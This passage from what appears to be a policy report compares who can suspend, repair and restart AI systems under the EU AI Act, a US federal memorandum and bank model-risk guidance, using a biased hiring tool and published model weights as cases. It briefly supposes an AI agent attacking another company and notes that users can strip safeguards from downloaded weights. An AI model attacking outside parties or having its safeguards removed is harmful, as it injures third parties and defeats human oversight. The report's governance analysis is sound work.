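European law is less clear. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the Act's reporting rules probably don't cover the hack for this reason, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the same doubt. But Apollo Research argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally. On that reading, European officials could act on a model that staff use every day, though perhaps not on one still in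 testing. Until a court settles the question, a developer could challenge any attempt to stop internal use by arguing that officials have no power over it.

### Who must act under the AI Act

After release, the problem is more often that several companies each have part of the power to act than that nobody has it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides duties between the provider (usually the system's developer) and the deployer.

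If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the Act, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with the deployer if a deployer reported the danger.

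The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor their AI systems and to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. They must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Nobody has to order the suspension, so an audit finding can lead directly to one. However, a deployer that never commissions an audit is less likely to have reason to think anything is wrong, and the duty to monitor only partly solves this.

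Companies can also change roles under Article 25. A deployer or any other company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. An employer that instructs a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become the provider of a high-risk hiring system, perhaps without realising it. When a company becomes the provider by putting its name on a system, a contract can allocate the duties differently, as activeMind.legal's *Article 25* shows.

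Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, the original provider must then give the new one technical documents, descriptions of known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put that condition in its terms of use, and an employer that ignored it would be responsible for a system it can't inspect.

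The amended Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Companies that break these cooperation rules can be fined.

### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a French retailer uses a vendor's software to screen job applications. The software sends each CV to a language model owned by a third company. An audit finds that the software shortlists 30% of applicants with traditionally French names but only 18% of similarly qualified applicants with North African names.

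The retailer can see these results and its own settings, but not why the scores differ. Its auditor could submit pairs of invented CVs that are identical except for the name. If the gap disappears, the cause is probably something associated with the names, such as a setting that favours applicants from certain districts, which the retailer could fix itself.

If the gap remains, the vendor can send the same pairs directly to the model, without its own scoring instructions. If there is still a gap, the model is at least part of the cause. If there is none, the vendor should check its instructions and any training it added. Only the model company can search the original training data for an explanation. Finding the cause might therefore require three companies to cooperate, and they should agree to do so when they sign their contracts.

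Checking real applicants is harder because EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The July amendments allow both the vendor and the retailer to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including invented data, would not work. Both companies must also limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. The amendments don't require the retailer to look for bias in this way.

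The vendor can probably make the most useful repair. It could hide names from the model, though the model might still infer an applicant's origin from schools or languages. It could also change the model's instructions or switch to another model. In the meantime, the retailer can have people read every application, but this helps only its own applicants. Retraining the model would take longest, and the model company might refuse to do it for one customer among thousands. After any repair, the auditor should repeat the test with new pairs of CVs.

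| Organisation | What it can see | What it can repair | What it can switch off | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Its results and settings | Its settings and hiring process | The tool in its own hiring | Fair treatment of its applicants, and suspending a dangerous tool |
| Vendor | Its instructions, added training and customers' results, if contracts allow | The tool | The tool for all customers, if it hosts the tool | Correcting, withdrawing or recalling the tool |
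| Model company | The model and its training data | The model | The vendor's access, if it hosts the model | Documents and cooperation for the vendor |

The retailer is the most exposed to claims from applicants. In general, an employer can't escape discrimination law by blaming its software, although it may be able to recover some of the cost from the vendor. Vendors may be liable to applicants too. In July 2024, a US federal judge let a discrimination claim against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used its tools.

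It is less clear who is responsible for the model if the vendor has trained it further. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that under the Act a general-purpose model is a component of an AI system, not a system itself. The Act has separate rules for models, and a small modification doesn't make the vendor the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines identify who must then ensure that the modification complies with the Act. The vendor is responsible for the hiring tool anyway, so the applicants lose little. But perhaps nobody has to update the model's documentation, and the next auditor may test the tool using an outdated description.

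Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn more generally that when laws don't make clear who audits what, and at which stage, responsibility spreads across many companies and accountability weakens. A written list of who must do what after an adverse finding would help, and the retailer could insist on one before buying the tool.

The retailer's decision to stop using the tool also does not protect people who apply to the vendor's other customers. Those applicants need the vendor to act, so an authority must be able to compel it if it does not, even when deployers can stop using the tool themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, whose local failures could spread across organisations and borders.

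The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so neither the retailer nor the vendor would have these duties under the Act in December 2026. Until those rules apply, discrimination law is the retailer's main legal reason to stop.

### Weights that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then copy them and run the model on their own hardware. The company can delete its download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete other people's copies or make anyone install the correction. Users can also remove many safeguards with further training.

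A regulator's power to recall models has the same limit, because the regulator can order known businesses to stop using or hosting a model but can't find every private copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that once weights are public, there is no company in which to station a supervisor.

The European Union's new ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent makes some allowance for systems that can't be recalled after release. When users get around the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the EU gives open-source release as an example. It wouldn't be sensible to require a recall that nobody could carry out, but the rule also means that a company may have less to do later if it gives up control at the start.

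Published weights have advantages for auditing. The hiring vendor could examine and adjust such a model without asking the model company for access, and the company couldn't cut the vendor off. But a developer can fully stop a model only before publishing its weights, so publication deserves a stricter check than the launch of a hosted service. In the invented case of a model two weeks from launch, the developer could release a hosted version with attachments disabled. If it published the weights instead, any user could build software that accepted attachments again.

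### Federal agencies and banks

Two American regimes place authority inside the organisation that uses AI, whoever developed it. One is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies in April 2025. Its rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. A reviewer inside the agency who didn't help develop the system must examine the impact assessment, and someone must accept the remaining risk.

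Agencies had a year to put these safeguards in place. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can waive a safeguard for a particular use after deciding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency publishes a summary.

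This is quite a good design for ordinary faults, because an agency must stop using a non-compliant system unless one named official justifies an exception. But that official works for the agency that wants the system, and "unacceptable obstacle" could be interpreted broadly. If a federal agency used the biased hiring tool during a recruitment drive, its managers would have an obvious argument for a waiver. The budget office would learn of the decision, but applicants would be relying on the agency to rule on its own use of the tool.

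Banks have been checking models for longer, though theirs were traditionally statistical tools for tasks such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of using models. It asks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

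The 2011 guidance also expects a bank's control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use. They may let the bank use a model before the usual checks are complete, but only temporarily and with other controls, such as a deadline for the checks or limits on use. An AI company could copy this by giving every exception an expiry date. The guidance isn't law, but bank examiners can raise weaknesses with management and, in serious cases, use their legal powers.

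The guidance also covers models that banks buy. A bank should check that a vendor's model suits its own purposes, even if it can't see the code, and should have a plan in case the model becomes unavailable. Such a plan also makes it easier to switch off a faulty model. For example, a retailer that has dismissed all its recruiters will hesitate to suspend its hiring tool, even if it has a legal duty to do so.

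But when federal banking agencies revised the guidance in 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", as Bodkin and colleagues report. The guidance still covers a formula that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that advises staff on them. The bank in the invented case would therefore get no instructions from it on who should be able to stop the new model.

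The bank could still apply the old principles voluntarily, and examiners can object to unsafe practices under their general powers. The agencies had a reason for caution, since methods for checking a credit formula may work badly on a chatbot. But the difficulty of checking a model doesn't justify leaving open who may restrict its use, and the agencies could have excluded generative AI from the detailed advice on testing and still applied the advice on authority to it.

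### Where the four positions agree

Supporters of all four positions can accept that the people running a system should be able to stop it immediately. An engineer who sees an agent attacking another company shouldn't have to wait for an auditor or an official, and an employer shouldn't need the vendor's permission to stop using a biased tool. They can also agree that whichever company controls a faulty component should repair it, and that somebody else should check the repair.

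People disagree about who should be able to overrule a developer that wants to continue. They disagree most about training and internal use, when outsiders know least and have the fewest legal powers. Those who want developers to decide would leave this to the company's leaders and board. Embedded auditors would have the practical advantage of already being on site. A public authority has a better claim to act for the people at risk, but it would struggle to follow every training run. It could set conditions before a run starts and decide whether a long pause should continue.

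Licensed verifiers could also work inside developers, but most proposals focus on whether a company or product meets the government's requirements. To cover internal use, a government would have to apply those requirements before release and guarantee verifiers access during development.

The case for requiring an outsider's approval is stronger for publishing weights than for hosting a model, because nobody can correct a mistake once the weights are public. Developers still have the best technical knowledge, but they can no longer argue that they will fix problems as they appear.

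The positions also differ on who may restart work after a stop. OpenAI decided for itself when to end its pauses in 2026, whereas a team that failed a comprehension audit would normally need the auditors to verify its repair before restarting. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, the developer could resume work after an emergency stop if the independent body did nothing.
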